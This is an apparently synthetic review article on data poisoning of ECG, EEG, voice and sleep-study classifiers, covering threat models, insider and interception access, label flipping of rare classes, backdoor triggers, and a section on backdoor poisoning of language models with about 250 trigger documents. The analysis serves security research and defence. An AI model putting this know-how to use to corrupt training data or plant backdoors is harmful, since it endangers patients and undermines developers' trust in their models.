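# Data poisoning attacks on diagnostic classifiers that use physiological signals

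## Diagnostic classifiers and the data they learn from

A diagnostic classifier is a program that takes a recording of a bodily signal, such as a heart trace or a sample of speech, and returns a diagnosis. Its developers collect recordings that doctors have labelled, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program until its answers largely match those labels. In a data poisoning attack, someone corrupts part of this labelled data so that the finished classifier makes errors. The errors may occur across all diseases or only for one.

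Most research on attacks against machine learning has dealt with images. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing*, a 2021 review by Wu, Xu and colleagues, found relatively few attacks on time series and even fewer on physiological signals. Heart and brain recordings differ from photographs in ways that matter to an attacker, and many of these differences come from how hospitals collect and label the recordings.

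### Signals and labels

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Each heartbeat appears as a small P wave, a sharp spike called the QRS complex and a broader T wave. Much ECG research relies on one public collection, the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, which holds 48 half-hour recordings from 47 people. Cardiologists labelled its roughly 110,000 heartbeats (Movassaghpour, Kargar and Bayani, 2026, *HAT‐ECG*).

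An electroencephalogram (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity, usually at the scalp. Its label may come from the recording itself or from other evidence. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues, 2024) used one dataset of each kind. In one, an expert clinician had marked the epileptic seizures in the recordings. In the other, a panel of dementia specialists had diagnosed Alzheimer's disease from cognitive tests, medical history and laboratory results, without consulting the EEG. The Alzheimer's labels are therefore harder to check than the seizure labels, which a second expert can dispute after looking at the recording.

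Voice samples are microphone recordings of speech or sustained sounds. *Secure and Robust Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Qayyum, Qadir and colleagues, 2020) reports that researchers have used them to identify voice disorders and other conditions that show in speech, such as dementia. The label is usually the speaker's diagnosis from a clinic.

An overnight sleep study, or polysomnography, records EEG, eye movements, chin muscle tone, leg movements and ECG. In *Patient-wise evaluation of sleep-disorder classifiers on the CAP Sleep Database*, Ifat, Mridul and Bhuiyan (2026) used recordings from a hospital in Parma, Italy, in which neurologists had assigned a sleep stage to each 30 seconds. Each patient also has a single diagnosis, such as insomnia, and most developers label every segment they cut from that patient's recording with it.

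### From sensor to diagnosis

The system that Movassaghpour and colleagues built processes an ECG in a fairly typical way. The recorder samples the voltage 360 times a second. A filter then keeps frequencies between 0.5 and 40 hertz (cycles per second), which removes slow drift and much of the interference from muscles and power lines. It would also remove most of any alteration an attacker had made to the raw recording outside that band. After rescaling the signal to run from 0 to 1, the software finds the peak of each QRS spike and extracts the 200 samples before it and the 100 after, a segment of about 0.8 seconds containing one heartbeat. Half an hour of recording yields over two thousand of these segments.

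The classifier can receive each segment as features, which are numbers that developers compute to summarise the signal, or as the waveform itself. *DeepArrhythmia* (2026), a system that labels individual heartbeats, computes 23 features per beat, including the time since the previous beat, the height of the spike and several statistics of the waveform's shape. A neural network given the waveform learns its own features. Prakash, Belkacem and colleagues (2025) write in *Advances in machine and deep learning for ECG beat classification* that this approach finds patterns that hand-made features miss.

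During training, the algorithm sees N segments x₁ to x_N with recorded labels y₁ to y_N. For each segment the classifier produces a probability for every possible diagnosis, and the algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal parameters θ to make this quantity, the cross-entropy loss, as small as it can:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

The loss grows when the classifier gives a low probability to the recorded label yᵢ. The formula has no term for the patient's true condition, so a false label affects the parameters in the same way as a true one.

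In the last step, a decision rule turns probabilities into a diagnosis. Aggul (2026), in *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, averaged the probabilities over all of a person's EEG segments and used a threshold of 0.5. Lowering such a threshold catches more sick people but also causes more false alarms.

### Poisoning, evasion and honest error

Evasion attacks alter an input to a finished classifier and leave its training data alone. Wu and colleagues describe an attack by Han and colleagues on a neural network that uses ECGs to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to stroke. Han's team added small, smooth disturbances to test recordings. Two medical specialists could not see the changes, but the network gave a different diagnosis for 74% of the recordings it had previously classified correctly. Unaltered recordings would still have received their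 usual diagnoses because the attack did not change the network.

To poison the same network, an attacker would change the data before training, for instance by relabeling some of the "atrial fibrillation" recordings as "normal". The trained network might then miss the arrhythmia in a patient's ECG, even though the attacker never altered that ECG. The fault stays in the classifier until someone retrains it on clean data.

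Label flipping changes the recorded diagnosis and leaves the signal as it was. Feature perturbation instead changes the waveform or the numbers computed from it. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also describes attacks that change both the signal and the diagnosis or insert invented examples. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has changed or added, so 500 altered recordings among 10,000 make a rate of 5%.

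Labels can also be wrong without an attacker, through honest error or disagreement. This is called label noise, and it is common in medical data. Qayyum and colleagues point out that trainees or automatic tools often do the labelling because experienced clinicians are scarce and hard to engage, and that even experts disagree on well-defined diagnostic tasks.

Sleep scoring offers the best figures on how much experts disagree when they label data. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Polysomnography in Transition* cites a 2022 meta-analysis that found a kappa of 0.76 overall but only 0.24 for N1, the lightest stage of sleep. In *Benchmarking performance of an automatic polysomnography scoring system*, two experts agreed on 78% of segments. *Overview of the hypnodensity approach to scoring sleep for polysomnography*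 reports a more extreme case, in which twelve manual scorings of one patient's night ranged from 0 to 67 minutes of deep sleep.

Agreement can be much better than this. *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring* reports a multi-rater kappa of 0.932 among three experts who scored 28,291 segments from 30 people, and attributes it to strict adherence to current scoring rules. All of these figures concern sleep stages, and experts may disagree more or less about a patient's diagnosis. Still, where two honest experts differ on one segment in five, a flipped label on a borderline segment looks like any other disagreement.

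### Few patients, many segments, rare diseases

Segmentation makes medical datasets look larger than they are. Aggul cut the EEGs of 121 children, about half of them with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), into 15,014 overlapping two-second segments. The data still came from only 121 children, so the best classifier's score of 73% had a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 66% to 80%. A poisoning effect of a few percentage points is hard to measure precisely in a group of this size.

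The poisoning rate is ambiguous because each recording contributes many heartbeats. In the MIT-BIH database, one recording has about 2,300, or 2% of the total. A poisoning rate of 2% could therefore mean that an attacker corrupted one patient's entire recording or a small share of the beats from every patient.

When a disease is rare, an attacker may be able to corrupt every example of it by changing a small fraction of the training data. *DeepArrhythmia* reports that normal beats make up 83% of the MIT-BIH database, while supraventricular ectopic beats, which are early beats that start above the heart's lower chambers, make up only 2.5%. Flipping every one of those labels to "normal" would erase the class at a poisoning rate of 2.5%. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) studies an even rarer condition, in which an extra electrical pathway links the heart's chambers.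 The study had 142 recordings with the condition and 471 times as many without it, so relabeling all 142 would change about 0.2% of the data.

### Why accuracy hides missed disease

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a classifier gets right. Sensitivity is the share of sick people it correctly identifies, and specificity is the same share for healthy people. Suppose 20 people in a test group of 1,000 are sick, and compare a classifier trained on clean data with a poisoned version that is biased towards labelling people healthy.

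| | Clean | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people identified, of 20 | 18 | 6 |
| Healthy people identified, of 980 | 960 | 972 |
| Accuracy | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 30% |
| Specificity | 98.0% | 99.2% |

The poisoned classifier misses twelve more sick people and raises twelve fewer false alarms. Both kinds of error affect accuracy equally, so accuracy stays the same, and a hospital that monitored only accuracy would not notice the change.

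Ayyub, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *TransECG-SSL*, calculated that a program calling every heartbeat normal would score 85.2% accuracy on their MIT-BIH test set. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the sensitivities for each class, would be 20%, the same as guessing among five classes. High accuracy can also hide frequent errors in a useful classifier that nobody has attacked. *DeepArrhythmia* labelled about 95% of MIT-BIH test beats correctly, yet it called 1,173 of 1,833 supraventricular beats normal. A poisoning study that reports only accuracy therefore does not show whether the attack caused missed disease, false alarms or both.

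### Splitting by patient

Developers test a classifier on data kept out of training. When recordings are divided into segments, a patient-wise split puts all of a person's segments in either the training set or the test set. A random split of segments puts parts of the same person's recording in both sets.

Randomly splitting segments into training and test sets inflates accuracy because segments from one person resemble each other. The shape of a heartbeat and the rhythm of an EEG are partly specific to the person, and electrode placement and equipment noise also differ between people's recordings. If every segment from a patient has the label "Parkinson's disease", a classifier can score well by matching a test segment to that patient's training segments and repeating the label. It can do this without learning anything about the disease, but this approach fails on a new patient.

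Aggul ran the best-controlled test of this effect, keeping the features and classifier settings fixed and changing only the split. The table lists those results with others. Figures for ADHD, Parkinson's disease and sleep disorders are balanced accuracies.

| Task | Random split | Patient-wise split | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD, EEG | 95.6% | 61.0% | Aggul |
| Parkinson's disease, EEG | 92.0% | 56.2% | Aggul |
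| Alzheimer's disease, EEG | 99.8% | 53.0% | Brookshire and colleagues |
| Seizures, EEG | 79.1% | 65.1% | Brookshire and colleagues |
| Sleep disorders, four published methods | 68.0–99.1% | 17.7–41.5% | Ifat and colleagues |
| Heartbeat type, ECG | 99.9% | 90.8% | Movassaghpour and colleagues |

The ECG gap is only a rough guide to the effect of the split, since the two runs may have differed in other ways. Performance fell less for seizure detection than for Alzheimer's diagnosis. Brookshire and colleagues offer a plausible reason, which is that each patient's recording contains both seizure and non-seizure segments, so recognising the patient does not reveal a segment's label. A modest fall in overall accuracy can also hide a much larger fall in sensitivity to one class. One neural network that *DeepArrhythmia* used for comparison had a sensitivity to supraventricular beats of 90.0% under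 a random split and 9.7% under a patient-wise split.

The weakness is common in published work. Brookshire and colleagues found that only 17 of 63 studies applying deep learning to EEG diagnosis clearly avoided it. Sometimes the data make it hard to avoid. One of the ECG collections in *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* has no patient identifiers, so the researchers compared all 142 positive recordings with each other to rule out near-duplicates.

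A patient-wise split does not remove every shortcut. In the sleep data that Ifat and colleagues used, 9 of 15 healthy volunteers were recorded on equipment other than the main system, compared with 2 of 79 patients. The healthy group was also far younger than most of the patient groups. The best patient-level classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 57%, and a model given only each person's age reached 50%.

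In poisoning experiments, a random split distorts the measured effect of the attack as well as the accuracy before it. If a researcher flips the labels on some of a patient's training segments while other segments from that patient are in the test set, errors on those test segments partly measure how well the classifier has memorised a false label for that patient. They are therefore a poor guide to its errors on new patients. The inflated starting score also exaggerates how much accuracy poisoning can destroy. The Alzheimer's classifier appeared to score almost 50 points above the 50% expected from guessing, but on new patients the margin was about three points.

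## What the attacker can reach, know and change

Security researchers use a threat model to describe an attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. Poisoning results are hard to interpret without one, because a classifier might fail against an attacker who controls a third of its training labels but withstand a technician who can alter a few dozen recordings.

### Goal, knowledge, access and budget

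An untargeted attack aims to lower overall accuracy, while a targeted attack aims to cause one kind of error, such as classifying atrial fibrillation as normal. A backdoor is a learned response to a hidden pattern, called the trigger. A backdoored ECG classifier might work normally until a recording contains a small bump of a particular shape, and then return the diagnosis that the attacker chose. The attacker wants to preserve accuracy on recordings without the trigger, since a drop would alert the developers. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) suggest motives such as financial gain, competition between health systems, sabotage and hostility towards a particular group of patients.

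An attack is white-box if the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters, and black-box if not. To flip labels at random, the attacker needs to know only the possible diagnoses. Knowledge of the model matters more when the attacker alters signals to mislead a particular network, because the attacker must calculate how that network will respond. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) measured the difference for photographs. The researchers slightly altered training images so that the finished classifier would mislabel one chosen test image. One method worked 85% of the time when the attacker knew which network the victim was building on, but 8.5% when the victim used a different one.

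The attacker's access determines which data they can change. *Adversarial Attacks to Machine Learning-Based Smart Healthcare Systems* (Newaz, Haque and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes data injection, in which the attacker adds examples without seeing or editing the existing ones, from data modification, in which the attacker edits the training data directly. The paper also includes logic corruption, in which the attacker tampers with the model itself, although this goes beyond data poisoning.

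The budget limits how much the attacker changes. Researchers usually express it as a number or share of training examples, or as a share of participants in joint training. When the attacker alters signals, the size of each alteration matters too. Schwarzschild's team found that every attack they tested became weaker when they limited the change in each pixel to about 3% of the full brightness range. A comparable limit for an ECG would be a maximum change in millivolts.

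### Points of access

Attackers can install malware on an unattended sensor, alter its hardware or swap it for a malicious copy (Onim and Thapliyal, 2025, *Detection of Physiological Data Tampering Attacks with Quantum Machine Learning*). This gives them control of the signal but not of the diagnosis. A doctor who diagnoses from the altered signal may then add a wrong label in good faith. If the diagnosis rests on other evidence, as with the Alzheimer's patients described earlier, the training set pairs a correct label with a false signal. One compromised device affects only the people who use it, but a malicious software update could affect every device of that model.

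In the system that Newaz and colleagues describe, sensors send readings over a short-range radio link such as Bluetooth to a phone, laptop or watch, which forwards them to a server. An attacker who intercepts the readings during upload can alter signals from many patients without touching their devices. The attacker can change labels only if they are sent with the signals, and labels often do not exist yet. For example, a neurologist scores a sleep study after the recording is complete.

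A dishonest annotator can change the labels, but not the signals, of the recordings they handle. If developers copy a patient's diagnosis to every segment, one false diagnosis mislabels all 960 half-minute segments of an eight-hour sleep study.

An employee with editing rights to the hospital database may be able to change signals and labels together or insert invented patients. Abtahi and colleagues point to technicians, data analysts and research coordinators, whose ordinary work involves contributing data. They also imagine an attacker who needs no database access and instead pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms, at a cost of $20,000 to $200,000. They have low confidence in this scenario and know of no precedent. The attack would also work less well for physiological signals than for written records, because a healthy person can invent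 chest pain but would still have a healthy person's ECG.

An attacker who altered the signals or labels in the public download of the MIT-BIH database could affect many research groups at once. Other groups would still have earlier copies, however, and comparing them with the altered version could expose the change. A new or rarely used dataset would probably have fewer earlier copies to compare against.

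Developers also download networks that others have trained. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, put a backdoor into a network for recognising American road signs and then retrained it on clean images of Swedish ones. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. A hospital could therefore inherit some of a backdoor's effect even if all its own data were clean.

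In federated learning, each participant, called a client, keeps its data and shares only updates to the model. A malicious client can change its own signals and labels before training, or ignore its data and send a false update. No client can inspect or edit another's recordings, so the others cannot check the malicious client's data.

### Four published threat models

The table compares the attackers in four works involving medical data. The third, *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning* (Zahir-Ismail and Shukla, 2025), is about a form of joint training in which each client runs the first layers of a neural network and a central server runs the rest.

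| Source | Attacker's position | Goal | Stated knowledge | What the attacker changes | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newaz and colleagues | Has access to the central computer during training | Untargeted or targeted errors; fewest devices compromised | Partial | Training data | 10%, 20% or 30% of the training data |
| Onim and Thapliyal | Intercepts data on its way to the cloud | Untargeted or targeted errors | White-box | Labels and signals | No rate given |
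| Zahir-Ismail and Shukla | Controls some clients in joint training | Untargeted or targeted errors | None about the model | Those clients' labels | 20% or 40% of clients |
| Abtahi and colleagues | Works at a hospital | Harm to a patient group, sabotage or gain | General type of model | Data handled at work | 100 to 500 samples |

Newaz and colleagues simulated a system that classifies readings from eight devices, including heart, blood pressure and brain activity monitors, into five medical conditions and six "regular activities", although the latter include heart attack and stroke. Poisoning 10% of the training data lowered accuracy by between 1.7 and 10.3 percentage points, depending on the learning algorithm. At 30%, accuracy fell by 27 to 28 points for a single decision tree, a neural network and logistic regression, but by only 2.2 points for a random forest, which combines the votes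 of many decision trees.

These figures are hard to apply to real patients. The team drew its 17,000 examples from separate public databases, one of them made up of synthetic fetal ECGs, so a single example apparently mixes readings from different people. The team also writes that it altered the "vital status" in the training data, a term that could mean the readings or the diagnosis. The experiment may therefore have tested feature perturbation, label flipping or both.

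Their threat model also has some contradictions. They assume that no device is compromised, yet one of the attacker's goals is to find the smallest number of devices to compromise. Perhaps the assumption describes the system before the attack, but they do not say so. They say the attacker has partial knowledge but then give the poisoner access to the model. In their evasion experiments, they classify HopSkipJump as white-box even though it needs only the model's decisions, not its internal workings.

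Onim and Thapliyal call both of their attacks "white-box". The term fits their adversarial perturbation, which uses the model's own response to calculate a small change in the signal, but it adds nothing to the description of label flipping, which an attacker can do at random. They also define perturbation as a change to a model's input, which is evasion, but then describe a model trained on the altered data, which is poisoning.

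The larger problem is that their interceptor may not be able to reach the labels. In one of their three datasets, the signals come from a wristband, but the stress labels come from cortisol in saliva samples. Someone intercepting the wristband's data would not see the saliva results. Another dataset has only one class, so its labels can't be flipped to a different diagnosis. Label flipping lowered their test model's accuracy by 22 to 50 points, but without a poisoning rate, readers can't tell how large an attack that took.

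Zahir-Ismail and Shukla describe access more clearly. Their malicious clients change only their own labels, and the central server is honest. They say the attacker doesn't know the model's structure or parameters, which is reasonable for label flipping. However, their targeted attack takes the class the classifier identifies best and relabels it as the class it identifies second best. To rank the classes, the attacker must know the joint classifier's accuracy on each one. A black-box attacker who can submit test cases and see the answers would fit this attack better than one who knows nothing about the model.

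They also define an untargeted attack as flipping labels at random, but in the experiment they gave every example on a malicious client the same label. For ECGs they used five clients with equal amounts of data, so one malicious client poisoned 20% of the data. That is far more than the few hundred samples Abtahi and colleagues consider.

In Abtahi and colleagues' threat model, a hospital employee can contribute bad data but cannot change the training program or the finished system. These limits fit an attacker who flips labels. They fit a backdoor attack less well, because someone must later put the trigger into a patient's recording. A technician who makes the recording might be able to do this, but a data analyst would not. Some of the scenarios avoid this problem by using a patient characteristic, such as demographic group, as the trigger. Abtahi and colleagues cite Gu and colleagues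 as evidence for image classifiers, but that study used added marks, such as a bright pixel or a yellow square. Success with such marks does not establish that a network will respond as reliably to a trait that varies from person to person.

### A fixed number or a share of the data

Abtahi and colleagues write that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a healthcare model whatever the size of its training set. Researchers usually state a poisoning budget as a percentage, which implies that a larger dataset is harder to poison. If Abtahi and colleagues are right, 250 poisoned recordings would do as much damage among a million as among ten thousand, and hospitals would gain no protection by pooling their data.

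The best evidence for this comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

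When they gave existing models further training, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to the backdoor's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) had earlier shown that only about 100 poisoned examples could make language models respond badly to chosen phrases.

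The rest of the evidence is weaker than Abtahi and colleagues suggest. They cite a later version of *BadNets* for the claim that networks trained on 10,000 and on a million images both need about 200 to 400 poisoned samples. The 2017 version does not make this comparison. Gu and colleagues report there that a backdoor in a digit classifier works even when triggered images make up only 10% of the training set, or around 6,000 of 60,000 images. Fewer might also have worked, but this experiment cannot support a figure of 400. Abtahi and colleagues also say the evidence includes some medical images, but the 2017 experiments used only digits and road signs. They cite a 2018 paper for vision transformers, although this type of image network was introduced in 2020.

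They also cite Rando and Tramèr (2023), *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, for success with 100 to 250 samples, but that figure covers only part of an attack. A backdoor that survived the whole training process required poisoning about 5% of the human ratings, or roughly 2,100.

Abtahi and colleagues also cite Schwarzschild and colleagues, who did find that percentages are a poor measure of the attacker's budget. Schwarzschild's team kept the poisoning rate at 1%, varied the size of the dataset and saw no consistent trend in the attacks' success. But the number of poisoned images grew with the dataset, so if that number alone decided the outcome, success should have risen or stayed high. In another test, they put 500 poisoned images into a standard collection of small photographs and trained networks from scratch. The best of six attacks succeeded 26% of the time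 and the other five less than 3%. These attacks made only slight changes to the images, which is harder than adding an obvious trigger and a false label, but the results still show that 500 poisoned samples are not enough for every kind of attack.

None of these experiments used physiological signals. They all tested backdoors or errors on chosen inputs, not whether a fixed number of bad examples lowers overall accuracy. Souly and colleagues wanted their models to behave normally without the trigger, so their result provides little evidence about untargeted poisoning.

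A simple calculation suggests why label flipping may follow a different rule. Suppose that a group of training segments look the same to the classifier. Of these, n have the true diagnosis and k have a flipped one. The cross-entropy loss for the group is smallest when the classifier gives the true diagnosis this probability:

p = n / (n + k)

With 250 flipped segments and 250 correctly labelled ones, the probability of the correct label is 50%. With 10,000 correctly labelled ones, it rises to 97.6% and the flipped labels hardly matter. A trigger changes the calculation because no clean segment contains it, so n is zero among segments with the trigger, and clean data elsewhere does not make the attacker's label less likely. The network still needs enough examples to learn the trigger, which may be why 100 documents were too few in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

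In label flipping, the number of poisoned examples matters mainly relative to the number of clean examples that resemble them, so the total size of the dataset can be misleading. Relabeling 250 of the roughly 2,700 supraventricular beats in the MIT-BIH database as normal would corrupt 9% of the class but only 0.2% of the database. Adding a million normal beats would make the corrupted share of the database much smaller but leave the corrupted share of the class unchanged. A large dataset may therefore offer little protection to patients with a rare disease, even if the flipped labels do not harm the classifier's overall performance.

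### History and documented cases

Research on poisoning medical classifiers goes back at least to 2014, when Mozaffari-Kermani and colleagues published *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare*. Newaz and colleagues cite it for an attack that adds false data to a model so that it misclassifies a patient with hypothyroidism (an underactive thyroid). Doctors diagnose this condition mainly from blood tests, so the study is an early example of poisoning medical data but not physiological recordings.

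None of the works discussed here documents a real poisoning of a medical signal dataset. Abtahi and colleagues, who drew on 41 security studies, describe their hospital scenarios as projections. Their estimate that a hospital would often take 6 to 12 months to notice an attack is also a judgement, not a measurement. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that attacks have not happened, because a hospital whose classifier began missing a disease would have more familiar explanations to consider first, such as careless labelling, new equipment or a change in its patients.

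## How flipped labels change a diagnosis

A classifier's estimated probability of disease is roughly the share of similar training recordings labelled "sick". Flipping labels changes that share, so a little algebra predicts which patients a poisoned classifier will miss. It also explains why 60 false labels may barely change the diagnoses or may remove much of the classifier's sensitivity, depending on whose labels are flipped.

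### From true to learned probabilities

Let p(x) be the true probability that a person with signal x has the disease. For a borderline ECG it might be 0.6, meaning that six in ten people with such a trace are sick. Suppose an attacker relabels a share a of the sick people as healthy and a share b of the healthy people as sick, picking at random within each group. A recording can then carry the label "sick" because the person is sick and kept the correct label, or because the person is healthy and received a false one. Adding the two probabilities gives q(x), the probability that the classifier learns:

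q(x) = (1 − a)p(x) + b(1 − p(x)) = b + (1 − a − b)p(x)

In *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise*, Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues (2021) start from the same formula to test whether the rate of label errors differs between two classes.

If the classifier diagnoses disease whenever q(x) is at least 0.5, solving for p(x) gives the true probability that a patient now needs in order to be called sick:

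cut-off = (0.5 − b) / (1 − a − b)

When a and b both equal a rate r below 50%, the cut-off stays at 0.5. Equal flipping pulls every probability towards 0.5 but moves none across it. At r = 20%, for example, a true probability of 0.95 becomes 0.77 and one of 0.02 becomes 0.21. At r = 50% the labels contain no information, and above that the diagnoses reverse.

*Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) proves that flipped labels can leave a classifier's decision boundary unchanged while lowering its confidence. This matters to any hospital that uses a cut-off other than 0.5. A screening programme might refer everyone with a probability of at least 0.2 in order to miss few cases. With 20% of labels flipped in each class, no learned probability is below 0.2, so the programme would refer everybody.

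Flipping labels in only one direction moves the decision boundary. If the attacker relabels only sick people, b is zero and the cut-off becomes 0.5 / (1 − a). The cut-off reaches 1 when half of the sick people are labelled healthy, and beyond that the classifier classifies everyone as healthy.

### A worked example

In a set of 1,000 recordings, 200 of them from sick people, an attacker who flips 60 labels at random will hit about 12 sick people and 48 healthy ones. That is 6% of each class, so the cut-off stays at 0.50. Flipping 30 labels in each class instead affects 15% of the sick and under 4% of the healthy, which moves the cut-off to 0.57. If all 60 flips fall on sick people, they still change only 6% of the data but 30% of the sick class, and the cut-off rises to 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71.

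To see who is affected, suppose the recordings fall into four groups, that recordings within a group look alike to the classifier, and that the 60 flips mislabel the same share of the sick people in each group.

| Signs of disease | Recordings | Truly sick | Probability learned from clean labels | Labelled sick after the attack | Probability learned from poisoned labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
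| Clear | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 63 | 0.63 |
| Borderline | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 42 | 0.42 |
| Weak | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 21 | 0.21 |
| None | 700 | 20 | 0.03 | 14 | 0.02 |

The clean classifier diagnoses disease in the first two groups, while the poisoned classifier diagnoses it only in the first. Among 1,000 new people in the same proportions, poisoning reduces the number of sick people identified from 150 to 90, so sensitivity drops from 75% to 45%. False alarms also fall, from 50 to 10, so accuracy drops only from 90% to 88%.

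The poisoned classifier newly misses patients whose true probability of disease lies between 0.50 and 0.71. They might have early or mild disease, or a poor recording. Patients with clear signs still get the right diagnosis, so a doctor who tried the classifier on a few obvious cases would not notice the problem.

Testing on poisoned labels can lead developers to choose the poisoned classifier over the clean one. If 30% of the sick people in the test set were also relabelled as healthy, the poisoned classifier would appear to score 88.6% and the clean one 87.0%. With enough test data, this cannot happen when sick and healthy labels are flipped at the same rate r, provided r is below 50%. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, shows that the error rate measured on the flipped labels is then r + (1 − 2r)e, where e is the true error rate, so the classifiers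 stay in the right order. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that no other pattern of flips preserves the order for every classifier and every dataset.

One-way flipping leaves the ranking of patients intact because q(x) still rises with p(x). *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a physics paper, makes the same point that only the classifier's cut-off becomes wrong. In the example, lowering the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.35 would restore every original diagnosis, but the hospital would need some trustworthy labels to find the new value.

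### Ambiguous signals and rare classes

The formula predicts that one-way flips do little harm when the signal alone determines the diagnosis. If everyone with a certain trace is sick and the attacker relabels 30% of them, the learned probability is still 0.7. Diochnos proves a more general result for such unambiguous cases, assuming that the labels an attacker may change are chosen at random and the attacker controls only whether to change each one. With enough data, a learner that picks the classifier with the fewest training errors then does no worse than it would under random flips at the same rate. Physiological signals rarely determine a diagnosis this clearly. Where experts disagree on one sleep segment in five, many signals lie in the range that a shifted cut-off affects.

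*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of vehicle sounds, relabelled 48 trucks as cars, 0.5% of the training data, and the classifier then called 95.7% of trucks cars. Trucks made up about 3% of the data, so the attack changed roughly a sixth of their labels, which by the formula raises the cut-off only to 0.6. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. It should have fallen by almost three points if the clean classifier had recognised the trucks, so that classifier had probably recognised few of them. That would fit a class with mostly ambiguous recordings, but it would also mean that the 95.7% overstates the attack's effect.

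With more than two diagnoses, the attacker's choice of false labels also matters. Suppose a heartbeat clearly belongs to one of five types. If the false labels are spread evenly over the other four types, the true label stays the most common until 80% of labels are false. If the false labels are all "normal", the limit is 50%. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) derives how the limit depends on the number of classes that receive the false labels.

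### Why equal flips still do harm

*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes random flipping as a way to reduce accuracy across all classes. The algebra seems to contradict this because it assumes unlimited data and a classifier flexible enough to learn q(x) exactly, neither of which is available in real training.

Flipped labels make good and bad classifiers harder to tell apart. By Diochnos's formula, if two classifiers' true error rates differ by 10 percentage points, their measured error rates differ by only 6 points when 20% of labels are flipped. Random variation shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings, so detecting a gap 0.6 times as large takes 1/0.36, or about 2.8 times, as much data. In general, N recordings with flip rate r are about as informative as N(1 − 2r)² clean ones. The effective sample size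 is therefore roughly 64% of N at a flip rate of 10%, 36% at 20%, 16% at 30% and 4% at 40%.

Even a better learning algorithm needs more examples as the flip rate rises. *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026) gives the minimum number of examples that any method needs to distinguish two classifiers, and at high flip rates this minimum grows in the same proportion as the rule predicts. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2016), in *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise*, checked the rule on an artificial checkerboard pattern. Decision trees needed 400 examples to reach 95% accuracy at a flip rate of 20% and 4,000 at 40%, a tenfold increase that is close to the ninefold increase the rule predicts.

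The loss is serious for small medical datasets. If 20% of the diagnoses in Aggul's group of 121 children were wrong, the group's data would be about as useful as data from 44 correctly labelled children. The 15,014 segments cut from their recordings would not help much, because the rule assumes that labels flip independently, and all of a child's segments share one label.

Flipped labels do more harm when the classifier memorises them. The loss on a recording is only 0.01 when the classifier gives its label a probability of 0.99, but 4.6 when the probability is 0.01. A false label that contradicts the rest of the data therefore produces a large loss, which further training can reduce by fitting that one recording. Deep networks have enough parameters to do this, and Zhao and colleagues note that such networks can memorise poisoned examples with little effect on ordinary ones. The resulting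 errors affect new patients who resemble the mislabelled ones.

A simple model, by contrast, may be unable to follow q(x), for example because its boundary is a straight line. Its best fit to the flipped labels can then differ from its best fit to the true labels. Poyiadzi and colleagues list the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, among the losses unaffected by flips at equal rates in both classes, but Ghosh and colleagues correctly say that it fails the condition for this. The losses for the two possible labels must add up to the same total at every score, whereas for the logistic loss the total is 1.39 at a score of 0 and 2.25 at a score of 2.

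### How different classifiers respond

A nearest-neighbour classifier compares a new recording with the most similar ones in the training set. If it uses only one neighbour, it copies that neighbour's label, even if the label was flipped. Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016), in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor to Random Noisy Labels*, prove that the one-neighbour classifier's error stays higher than it would be with correct labels, however large the training set grows. For a disease that the signal identifies perfectly, the error rate approaches the fraction of labels that were flipped.

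Voting among more neighbours removes most of this error. When all the neighbours have the same true diagnosis and 20% of labels are flipped, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time with five neighbours and 0.4% with fifteen. Gao and colleagues find that unequal flips still produce the wrong majority for patients between the old and new cut-offs. Voting also fails if the neighbours are segments from one mislabelled patient.

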